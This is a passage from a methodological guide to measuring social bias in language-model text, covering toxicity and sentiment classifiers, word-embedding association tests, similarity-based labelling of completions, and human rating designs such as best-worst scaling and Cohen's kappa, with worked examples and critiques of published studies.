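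The classifier's training texts also covered only a few groups. *BOLD* therefore restricted its regard scores to women and men and to European and African Americans, though its prompts cover many other groups. A researcher studying age or disability would need to collect new labels first.

### Toxicity

Toxicity classifiers were first developed to moderate online comments. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers that use or study the service and argue that it was never fit for its central role in research.

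One of their objections concerns what a Perspective score means. The score runs from 0 to 1 and looks like the probability that a text is toxic, but Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. If only 2% of a language model's output is toxic, about 16% of the texts with that score would be toxic. A researcher who counts everything above a fixed cut-off may therefore be counting mostly harmless texts. The problem is worse when the false alarms are spread unevenly across social groups, as they often are. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

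Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving researchers a way to stay on an older version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to score new texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets, so researchers will still be able to compare other classifiers with it on those texts. For new studies, it is safer to use a classifier that runs on the researcher's own computer, save the exact version and score all groups' texts with it.

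Offensive language and disrespect for a group overlap only partly. Akyürek and colleagues cite a GPT-2 sentence in which a bride is raped. Detoxify, an open classifier, gave it a toxicity of 0.98. The sentence is disturbing, but it doesn't insult brides. Classifiers can also give low scores to text that is demeaning but polite. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, asked a model how asexual people earn money. It answered that they may have a physical or mental flaw that stops them from earning any, and Detoxify gave this answer a toxicity of only 0.25. VADER gave it a strongly negative sentiment score of −0.86, but misjudged another text that insulted women's intelligence and suggested that a man might help one of them understand. VADER rated that text a clearly positive 0.65, perhaps because of words such as "like" and "help",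 while Detoxify gave it a toxicity of 0.83.

### Flattering stereotypes

None of the three scores is designed to detect a stereotype that sounds like praise. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) lists words associated with particular nationalities in texts with positive, negative or neutral regard. For "Chinese", the positive list includes "scientists", "innovation", "engineering", "ambitious" and "wise". Each text may be fair to the people it describes. But if a model wrote stories in which most Chinese characters were ambitious engineers, many readers would recognize a cliché, while a regard score would rate each story as positive towards the group.

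High sentiment scores are hard to interpret. In Wald and Pfahler's study, texts generated by the open model GPT-Neo had a mean sentiment of 0.32 for prompts about Asian people, 0.22 for White people and 0.15 for Black people. The score for Asian people could reflect respectful texts, clichés about diligence or both. To find out, a researcher has to define the suspected stereotype, such as attributing a character's success to a gift for mathematics, then count how often it appears and compare the counts between groups. Readers can help decide which patterns to look for.

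### Texts near the positive ceiling

VADER adds up word values over the whole text, so long, cheerful texts all score close to 1. A story whose only listed words are ten uses of "good" has a total of 19 and scores 0.980. With twenty uses, it scores 0.995. If stories about group A had twenty uses and stories about group B had ten, the sentiment gap would be just 0.015. Adding one "horrible" to the shorter story lowers its score only to 0.974, although a sentence with "horrible" as its only listed word would score −0.54.

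Classifier scores have a similar ceiling, because softmax turns every confident judgement into a number close to 1. This probably affects today's chat models more than GPT-2, since they write longer texts and tend to be upbeat. Pan and colleagues found that the stories they studied were mostly cheerful unless the prompt specified conflict.

A histogram shows whether the scores are bunched at the top. If they are, the researcher can score each sentence separately and compare the share of negative sentences, or the lowest score in each text. A single condescending line can then affect the result, though the classifier may misjudge a sentence that depends on the one before it.

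### Scorers that react to the group's name

A scorer may change its rating just because a text names a group. For this reason, Huang and colleagues used their simple word count as a third scorer. They cited a 2018 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad that found race and gender bias across more than 200 sentiment systems. The word count was right on only 69.6% of the film-review sentences, against 92.7% for the BERT classifier, but it had no learned associations with the groups.

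Sentiment models still have social biases of their own. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) tested 38 sentiment models for Bengali on pairs of sentences that expressed different identities. Half of the models rated Bangladeshi identity more positively than Indian identity, and 26% did the reverse. Nine models, or 24%, favoured female identities. A researcher who used one of these models to compare texts about Bangladeshis and Indians could find a bias in either direction, depending on the model.

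A toxicity classifier can be accurate overall and still be biased against particular groups. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, reports an AUC of 0.97 for the Perspective classifier, meaning that Perspective gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. The same paper warns that such classifiers can assign higher toxicity to harmless mentions of some groups. If those mentions are a small part of the test data, errors on them barely affect the AUC.

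Word lists have this problem too, because some names for groups are also ordinary words with a positive or negative value. In Wald and Pfahler's study, GPT-Neo's mean sentiment was 0.43 for prompts about rich people and 0.01 for prompts about poor people. They point out that VADER scores "rich" as positive and "poor" as negative, and that models often repeat words from the prompt. Under VADER's formula, a single word worth ±2 gives an otherwise neutral sentence a score of ±0.46. Repeating the prompt could therefore produce a large gap even if the model portrayed the two groups in the same way. The toxicity scores of the same texts differed little between rich and poor. For "gay", however, the toxicity scores were unreliable because the classifier rated the word itself as severely toxic.

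Researchers can test the scorer without a language model by writing a few dozen neutral sentences, inserting each group's name in turn and scoring the results. Any consistent difference between groups comes from the scorer. Because the prompt contains the group's name, Magee and colleagues scored their texts both with and without it. Akyürek and colleagues kept the prompt because classifiers are rarely trained on half-sentences and may score them badly. Scoring both versions takes little extra work and shows whether the choice changes the results. If the names affect the scores, researchers can replace the scorer or use human ratings to correct the estimate.

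### When the choice of scorer decides the result

Two programs that supposedly measure the same thing can reach opposite conclusions about the same texts. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 continue prompts about women and men, and divided the mean toxicity for women by that for men. They tried four combinations of temperature and text length:

| Prompts | Detoxify | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (*BOLD*) | 1.60 to 1.83 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
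| Simple templates | 1.22 to 1.88 | 1.29 to 1.41 |

In all four settings with the Wikipedia prompts, Detoxify rated the texts about women as much more toxic and Perspective rated them as less toxic. With the simple templates, both rated the texts about women as more toxic. Akyürek and colleagues also report a conflict between VADER and a second sentiment scorer, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the model they link to is a version of DistilBERT trained to answer questions, not to rate sentiment.

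Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, compared whole methods instead of single programs. They ranked five models with a version of Huang and colleagues' sentiment test, a multiple-choice benchmark and a language model acting as judge. For gender, Google's flan-t5-xl came first with the judge and last on the sentiment test. For nationality, a small Llama model came last on the benchmark, second with the judge and third on the sentiment test.

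Some of this disagreement is expected, since answering a multiple-choice question without relying on stereotypes is a different skill from writing in an even tone. Chance may explain some of the rest. The sentiment test ranked each model by the largest Wasserstein-1 distance between any two groups. For nationality, it used about ten prompts for each of 31 groups, which makes 465 pairs. If each prompt had a single response, two identical groups with evenly spread scores would be about 0.14 apart on average, and the largest of 465 such distances would be much higher. A ranking based on that maximum could easily change if the same test were run again.

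Scorers sometimes agree. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write 2,000 sentences each, beginning with "We are" or "They are". According to a trained classifier, the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are", and the odds of a positive one were 93% higher after "We are". VADER showed similar trends. The difference was large, each model supplied many sentences, and the study tested whether models write more warmly about "us" than about "them", which is close to what sentiment scorers measure.

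Researchers should choose their main scorer before they see the results, or they may report the one that gave the most striking gap. Akyürek and colleagues recommend publishing a table with several scorers, prompt sets and generation settings, plus human ratings for some of the texts. The human-rated texts should include some on which the scorers disagree. They should also include randomly chosen texts, including ones that every scorer rated neutral, because several scorers can miss the same insult.

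## Measuring distances between word and text vectors

A researcher can also look for bias in the vectors that represent words, without scoring any texts. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from a corpus, a large collection of text, by tracking which words occur near each other. If the vectors for women's names are closer to the vector for "family" than to the one for "career", that reflects how the people who wrote the corpus used those names. Some newer studies use vectors for whole texts to measure how close a model's output is to a stereotyped sentence.

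### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A program multiplies the vectors' matching numbers, adds up the products and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if "she" is (1, 0), "he" is (0, 1) and "nurse" is (0.8, 0.6), then "nurse" has a similarity of 0.8 with "she" and 0.6 with "he". Real word vectors often have 300 numbers rather than two, but the calculation is the same.

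A similarity of 0.8 means little on its own, because in some sets of vectors most words lie close together. Tests of bias therefore compare similarities with each other.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known test of this kind is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and *Science* published the final version in 2017. WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, using closeness between vectors instead of people's reaction times.

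The test needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, such as European American names (*X*) and African American names (*Y*). The other two contain attribute words, such as pleasant words like "love" and "peace" (*P*) and unpleasant ones like "filth" and "murder" (*Q*). The association of a single target word *w* is

s(*w*) = mean cosine similarity of *w* with the words in *P* − mean cosine similarity of *w* with the words in *Q*

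A positive value means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size then compares the two groups:

effect size = (mean of s for *X* − mean of s for *Y*) / standard deviation of s over all words in *X* and *Y*

In an invented example, each group has two names:

| | First name | Second name | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Group Y | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

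The means differ by 0.20 and the sample standard deviation of the four values is 0.129, so the effect size is 1.55, which is very large given a maximum of about 2. If all four values were ten times smaller, the means would differ by only 0.02 and the standard deviation would be 0.0129, but the effect size would still be 1.55. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and it can be large even when the difference between them is tiny, so it makes sense to publish the difference in means as well.

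*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out that a large effect size can also be due to chance. The WEAT checks for this with a permutation test, which divides the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Four names allow only six divisions, so although the real division gives the largest difference, its p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is far from significant. Two lists of eight names allow 12,870 divisions, which is enough for a useful test.

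Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the WEAT to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and compared the results with published Implicit Association Tests:

| Association | Effect size in word vectors | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.41 | 1.17 |
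| Men with career, women with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Men with maths, women with arts | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 1.24 | 1.47 |

All five associations point in the same direction in the vectors as in people. But the sizes aren't comparable, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn, because the human figures depend on how much people vary and the vector figures on how much words vary. The 1.81 for career and family therefore doesn't mean that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people who took the test.

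Later work raised further doubts about the effect size. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. According to *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), an effect may also be an artefact of how word vectors are distributed in the vector space.

Word choice also affects the results, especially in translation. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that an existing Spanish version of the test kept English names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. Its nouns for both science and art were mostly feminine, such as *ciencia* (science) and *novela* (novel). Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have closer vectors, so the test partly measured grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant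 and colleagues often replaced these nouns with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms.

### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

The WEAT compares only two groups at a time, and its effect size doesn't show what a program that uses the vectors might do. *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2019) proposed an alternative, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), to address both problems.

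One method is to train a simple classifier on a published list of positive and negative words to predict, from a word's vector, the probability that the word is negative. The classifier then rates words for nationalities or religions, which should be neutral. If it rates one nationality as more likely to be negative than another, the difference comes from the positions of their vectors, provided the word list is unbiased.

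To summarize the probabilities *f* for *t* groups in one number, they convert them into shares that add up to 1, and compute how far these shares are from equal (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

*p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₜ)

RNSB = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*t* × *p*ᵢ)

A score of 0 means that all groups have the same probability. Sweeney and Najafian tested three widely used sets of vectors:

| | GloVe | Word2vec | ConceptNet |
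|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

ConceptNet, which also draws on curated sources, had by far the lowest scores. The individual probabilities are also useful because they show which groups the classifier associates with negative words.

The summary score has a weakness similar to that of the WEAT effect size. If the classifier gives the words for three groups probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of being negative, the score is 0.15. The score is the same for probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, although the classifier then rates all three words as very unlikely to be negative. If the probabilities are all 0.9, the score is a perfect 0.

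The score also doesn't show which group is worse off. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) needed to distinguish biased vectors from ones that researchers had overcorrected. For two groups, they replaced the score with the difference between the groups' average probabilities, divided by the sum of those averages. The result is positive for one kind of vector and negative for the other.

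### Labelling a completion by its nearest reference sentence

A vector can also represent a whole text, so researchers can use cosine similarity to label what a model writes. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) did this in *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models*, their study of Nepali culture. They wrote over 2,400 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence states a stereotype and the other counters it. One pair is "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed to enter temples" and "In Nepal, temples welcome all castes". (Dalits are people whom the caste system ranks lowest.) Seven language models continued the stereotyped sentence from its first six tokens, writing up to 200 more.

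A program then compared each completion with both sentences. It labelled the completion stereotypical if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence was above 0.7 and higher than its similarity to the other sentence. It labelled all other completions anti-stereotypical. By this rule, between 74.0% and 75.5% of completions were stereotypical, depending on the temperature.

The vectors in this study came from TF-IDF, an older method that gives each word a weight based on how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. Two texts are similar under this method only if they share words. The following invented completions show what can go wrong. The figures count every word equally:

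| Completion | Similarity to stereotype | Similarity to counter-sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false that in Nepal Dalits are not allowed to enter temples. | 0.83 | 0.34 | stereotypical |
| In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed to enter temples, since gods check surnames first. | 0.80 | 0.33 | stereotypical |
| Priests turn Dalits away at the temple door. | 0.12 | 0.00 | anti-stereotypical |

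The first completion denies the stereotype and the second mocks it, but both repeat its words. The third describes the same exclusion in different words, and the rule counts it as evidence against bias. Giving rare words more weight would change the figures, but the denial and the joke would still be closer to the stereotyped sentence than the third completion. Vectors from a language model would probably reflect that "turn away" and "not allowed to enter" are related. But a sentence and its denial could still have similar vectors, because they share a topic and most of their words.

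The prompts may also have raised the rate. If each word counts as a token, the model in the temple example had to continue "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed", which already describes Dalits being excluded from something. Even a completion that reports and condemns such exclusion would share many words with the stereotyped sentence.

Pandey and Chhetri's published numbers are also inconsistent with the rule they describe. They report an average similarity of about 0.22 between the completions and the stereotyped sentences. TF-IDF similarities are never negative, so if 74% of completions had scored above 0.7, the average would have been at least 0.52. Perhaps the program didn't apply the threshold, in which case the 74% shows only that most completions were closer to the sentence that supplied their opening words.

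Annotators checked the sentence pairs and confirmed the bias category of 92% of them, but Pandey and Chhetri report no such check for the completion labels. They found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether its completion would be labelled stereotypical, and concluded that models have two different kinds of bias. Errors in the labels could also explain the poor prediction. Before using a rule like this, researchers can write a few dozen denials, jokes and paraphrases and check how it labels them.

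### Whether readers perceive the associations

A WEAT score is hard to check against readers' judgement because it describes an entire corpus, and nobody can read hundreds of thousands of articles. In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead built small sets of sentences that changed the vectors in a known direction, and asked people to read samples from those sets.

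The sentences came from a corpus of 697,913 German news articles and were about Italians, whom the corpus portrayed in a fairly balanced way. One set linked Italians with admiration, one with fear and one with neither. The links were indirect. For example, one sentence mentioned an Italian actor, and another, about a different actor, called a performance admirable. There weren't enough sentences that linked Italians with fear, so the researchers took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality to Italian.

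Müller and colleagues tested whether the sentences had the intended effect on the vectors by removing all other mentions of Italians from the corpus, adding one set at a time and training new GloVe vectors. They did this 100 times for each set because vectors based on few mentions are unstable. The median scores were in the expected order, with the neutral set closer to admiration than to fear.

They then recruited 1,937 German-speaking readers. Each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated, on seven-point scales, how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear the sentences expressed. Eight of the nine predictions held. The exception was that readers of the admiration set saw no less fear than readers of the neutral set. The difference between the sets explained 20% of the variation in ratings of positive or negative portrayal (η² = 0.20), 21% for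 admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had planned for an effect as small as 2%.

This is good evidence that vectors can detect something that readers also notice. It is less clear that the readers noticed the indirect links. Half of the sentences in the fear set contained an explicit fear word, though not about Italians, and reading 25 of them may have made the whole set seem gloomier. A control set with the same fear sentences but neutral sentences about Italians would help separate the two explanations.

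The study also covered only one group, which Müller and colleagues chose because they expected opinions about it to be easy to shift. The readers were unusually well educated, and Italian immigrants might have judged the sentences differently. No one was asked whether the portrayal was unfair.

### Comparing vectors with surveys and reaction times

Another way to test vectors is to compare them with what people believe. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 online workers to rate 57 kinds of people, such as mothers, judges, teenagers and thugs, on 17 dimensions, including gender, age, race, strength, goodness and links with institutions such as family or politics. For each dimension, they computed the correlation between the average ratings and the positions of the words for these people in 12 sets of vectors.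 They also tried several ways of choosing the attribute words and measuring the positions, and repeated the analysis on three older surveys.

The average correlation between vector measurements and survey answers was 0.32 across all surveys and methods. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the answers, although Joseph and Morgan describe it as a close match. The match depended more on what they measured than on the method they used. Vectors matched the survey much better for gender than for race, and best for links with institutions.

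How well the vectors match the survey answers on each dimension depends largely on how widely those answers vary, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two. If people rate most of the words on a list as similar in race, there is little variation for the vectors to match. Joseph and Morgan therefore note that a list with more words linked to race and fewer linked to gender might have reversed the result.

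They also looked at individual beliefs, using the best method for each dimension. On average, the vectors ordered about 75% of word pairs the same way as the survey, compared with 50% for guessing. The vectors were most accurate on extreme beliefs that most people shared. Respondents estimated that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals were Black, the highest figures for any of the words, and the vectors ranked both words correctly. The vectors were less accurate on less extreme cases such as "liberal". Researchers can therefore trust strong associations more than weak ones, but the associations that nobody has noticed yet may be weak.

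In a 2024 conference paper, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues tested whether distances between words in 663 model variants, from simple word counts to Llama 2, helped to predict how quickly people responded to the same pairs of words. They calculated the response times from the results of 802,070 British and American people who took an Implicit Association Test about gender and careers. Their baseline model accounted for country, word frequency and word length.

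Distances from 42.5% of the variants improved the prediction. The best correlation with reaction times was 0.62, for a large language model, but a small word2vec-style model with 100 numbers per word reached 0.60. Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two vectors, had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for cosine similarity.

Porshnev and colleagues repeated the analysis on the other half of their participants and got almost identical correlations. This shows that the results hold for new people, but both halves responded to the same words, so the results may not hold for new words. More than half of the variants didn't help, so a researcher can't assume that a set of vectors reflects human associations just because it is convenient.

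### Corpus, belief and harm

An association in a corpus, a belief in a population and harm to a reader are three different things. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how closely the names of 50 occupations were associated with female words and the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. A vector for "nurse" that lies close to "she" may therefore reflect the fact that most nurses are women, which people are right to believe. Harm can arise when a model writes a hundred hospital stories in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man, and someone has to look at the stories to find that out.

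A corpus may also not reflect what people believe. Writers often leave out what they expect readers to assume, so a common assumption may leave little trace in the text. In the study by Kohankhaki and colleagues, for example, the race of White people is rarely mentioned. Web text also mixes different populations and overrepresents people who write a lot. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias, so even a clear result doesn't show whether people would openly endorse the association.

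When vectors match a survey, both can reflect prejudice. The vectors for "thug" agreed with what Joseph and Morgan's respondents believed about race, so they are a reasonably accurate measure of that belief, but this doesn't make the belief fair. Beliefs also don't always determine behaviour. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which Implicit Association Test scores failed to predict how well people cooperated.

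### Whether biased vectors predict biased applications

Many researchers tried to make vectors less biased, assuming this would make the programs that use them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this assumption on two kinds of program. The first decides whom a pronoun refers to. It is biased if it does better on "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed" than on the same sentence with "she", where both pronouns refer to the physician. The second detects hate speech, and is biased if it works better for tweets about one group than for tweets about another.

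They trained word vectors in English and Spanish and made them more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the corpus or by moving the vectors after training. For each version, they computed a WEAT effect size and measured the bias of a program that used the vectors. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between the two measures held in all conditions. For pronouns, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec vectors, but there was none with fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. For hate speech, the correlation was negative in some conditions.

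Katô and Miyao suspected that the two measures had captured different biases. One of the WEAT lists was about maths and the arts, for example, while the pronoun test was about occupations. They repeated the experiment in English with 45 sets of vectors, taking the words for the WEAT from each program's test data. For pronouns, the correlation between the WEAT and the program's bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words.

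The high correlations come from a favourable case, because Katô and Miyao had used the matched words both to change the vectors and to measure them, and the pronoun test depends on those same words. A low WEAT score also didn't guarantee fairness. When the score was 0, the program still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao could not explain why hate speech was different, but they suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, and that word vectors can't account for this.

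Results for language models are mixed too. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of a model's internal bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications. The correlation disappeared (*r*² = 0.025) when the researchers computed the internal measure on a different dataset from the application's. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak links after further training and stronger ones when users adapted a model through prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure before and after adaptation and found that biases in the original model can carry over.

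Bias inside a model can matter for its applications, but a vector score may not show how much. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend the WEAT for describing human-written text, but not for measuring bias in models. Developers of a story assistant could look for a set of words and vectors that predicts bias in its stories, but they would still have to measure the bias in the stories to check that the prediction was right.

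## Collecting ratings from readers

A researcher who wants ratings has to choose the readers, the question and the form of the answers.

### Who reads

Many researchers recruit crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 language models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages, and found 1,580 pairs of traits that the models combined unusually often, such as being Jewish and working in finance. They then recruited 247 people in the UK to judge 50 pairs each, so about eight people judged each pair. Using crowd workers makes it affordable to collect this many judgements. But these readers in the UK also judged pairs that appeared only in Hindi or Arabic stories, and they may not know what those pairs imply where those languages are spoken.

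Experts apply a rating scheme more consistently than crowd workers, especially in technical fields such as law. But James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, that experts can also agree because they share a bias. For contested subjects such as offensiveness, James considers a more varied crowd valuable even though its ratings are noisier.

Members of the group a text describes can rate it differently from outsiders. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate machine-generated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When they disagreed, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women and about Black, Jewish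 and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

Some of the 27.5% disagreement is probably due to chance. If every reader, member or not, had a 30% chance of calling a certain post toxic, two three-person panels deciding by majority vote would disagree about it 34% of the time. But chance doesn't explain why the disagreements lean in one direction for some groups and in the other for Asian people. Researchers therefore can't simply replace members' ratings with outsiders' ratings, or correct outsiders' ratings by assuming they are always too lenient.

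### What to ask

The same text can get very different ratings depending on the question. A reader might find the sentence about the blind woman and her coffee cheerful in tone, condescending towards blind people, not personally offensive, and harmful if a model keeps writing sentences like it. Readers asked to rate "bias" have to choose which of these to rate. The written statement of harm should specify which one the study needs.

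The question should also specify whose reaction raters are judging. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so raters outside the group had to guess how its members would feel. These raters' higher scores may reflect caution in guessing more than their own discomfort.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked readers two questions about each pair of traits, in varying order. Readers rated, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", whether the pair reinforces a harmful stereotype, and said whether it is common in real life. This lets a reader say that most nurses are women and still object to a model that portrays every nurse as a woman.

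Giving raters a definition doesn't guarantee that they will agree. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, two groups of internet users judged messages about refugees, and one group saw a definition of hate speech first. That group's opinions moved closer to the definition, but agreement stayed very low. A definition is still worth giving, because without one the researcher doesn't know what the ratings measure.

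### Yes or no, or five points

A yes/no label is quick to give and easy to count, but it hides differences in strength. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) collected ratings of the same 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in several formats. One tweet complained that migrants always get a seat and never pay. Its correct label was "no" under the yes/no scheme, the same as for a friendly tweet, but "negative and polite" on a five-step scale from positive to openly inciting hatred.

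With yes/no labels, about 16% of the tweets were labelled hateful. On the five-step scale, only about 27% were neutral or positive, and half were negative but open to dialogue. To get a percentage of hateful tweets from the scale, the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Counting tweets with an average rating below −0.5 as hateful gives 25%, and lowering the cut-off to −1 gives 10%. The scale also covered the writer's tone and intention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rating format.

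People use rating scales differently. One reader's 4 may be another's 3, and some readers avoid the ends of the scale. A reader's standard can also shift during the work, as raters have reported in interviews. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had workers rate how positive or negative words and short phrases are on a nine-point scale. The same workers rated 180 of these terms twice, minutes to days apart. In 37% of cases, the worker's second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average.

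### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling avoids numerical ratings altogether. The reader sees four texts and marks, for example, the most offensive and the least offensive. *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, shows why this is efficient. If A is the most offensive and D the least, the reader has settled five of the six possible pairs:

| Pair | More offensive |
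|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A |
| A and D | A |
| B and D | B |
| C and D | C |
| B and C | unknown |

Each text appears in several sets with different neighbours. Its score is then

score = (times marked most offensive − times marked least offensive) / number of sets it appeared in

If a text appears in eight sets and readers mark it most offensive five times and least offensive once, its score is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) applies the same formula to 718 judgements of which sentence in a set gives the most intense praise and which the least.

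Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, using the same number of judgements for each method. They randomly split the judgements in half, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the nine-point scale. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the nine-point scale. Best-worst scaling reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many judgements as the nine-point scale.

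However, some judgements take longer than others. Marking a set of four words takes a moment, but marking four stories means reading all of them. If the 30% figure held for stories, and reading took up nearly all the time, best-worst scaling would take 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as long as rating the stories one by one.

Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, timed both methods on messages in which employees praise a colleague, looking for remarks such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Trained linguists needed about 45 minutes to sort 107 sentences into categories of bias and about three and a half hours to compare them in sets of four. The scores from the comparisons had a correlation of 0.72 with the share of linguists who had marked any bias in the sentence. Counting simple labels from several readers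 therefore produced much of the same ranking in far less time.

The method also works badly when bias is rare. In a larger collection, Glenn and colleagues found perceived bias in 452 of 4,224 sentences, or about 11%. At that rate, about 64% of random sets of four would contain no biased sentence, but readers would still have to pick the most biased one.

Best-worst scores are also relative. Every set has one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero whether the texts are vicious or bland. In an invented example, each set contains two texts about group A and two about group B, and readers find the texts about B slightly more offensive. They always mark a text about B as most offensive and one about A as least offensive, so the averages are 0.5 for B and −0.5 for A. The gap would be the same if the texts about B were appalling. A study of a sentiment or regard gap therefore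 usually needs a rating scale, which measures how bad the texts are. Best-worst scaling is useful for ordering short texts that would all get nearly the same rating.

### Kappa

Two readers can often give the same label by chance, particularly if both say "harmless" nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of texts on which the readers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

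In this invented example, two readers label 100 texts from each of two models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first reader says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reader says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.23** |

For the second model, each reader calls 7% of texts harmful. By chance, both would say "harmful" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of texts and "harmless" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5%, a total of 87%. Agreement can exceed chance by at most 13 percentage points, so ten disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

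In practice, raters often agree on most items while kappa is close to zero. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three people classified clinical trials, nearly all of one type. They agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90% of items, but kappa was −0.011.

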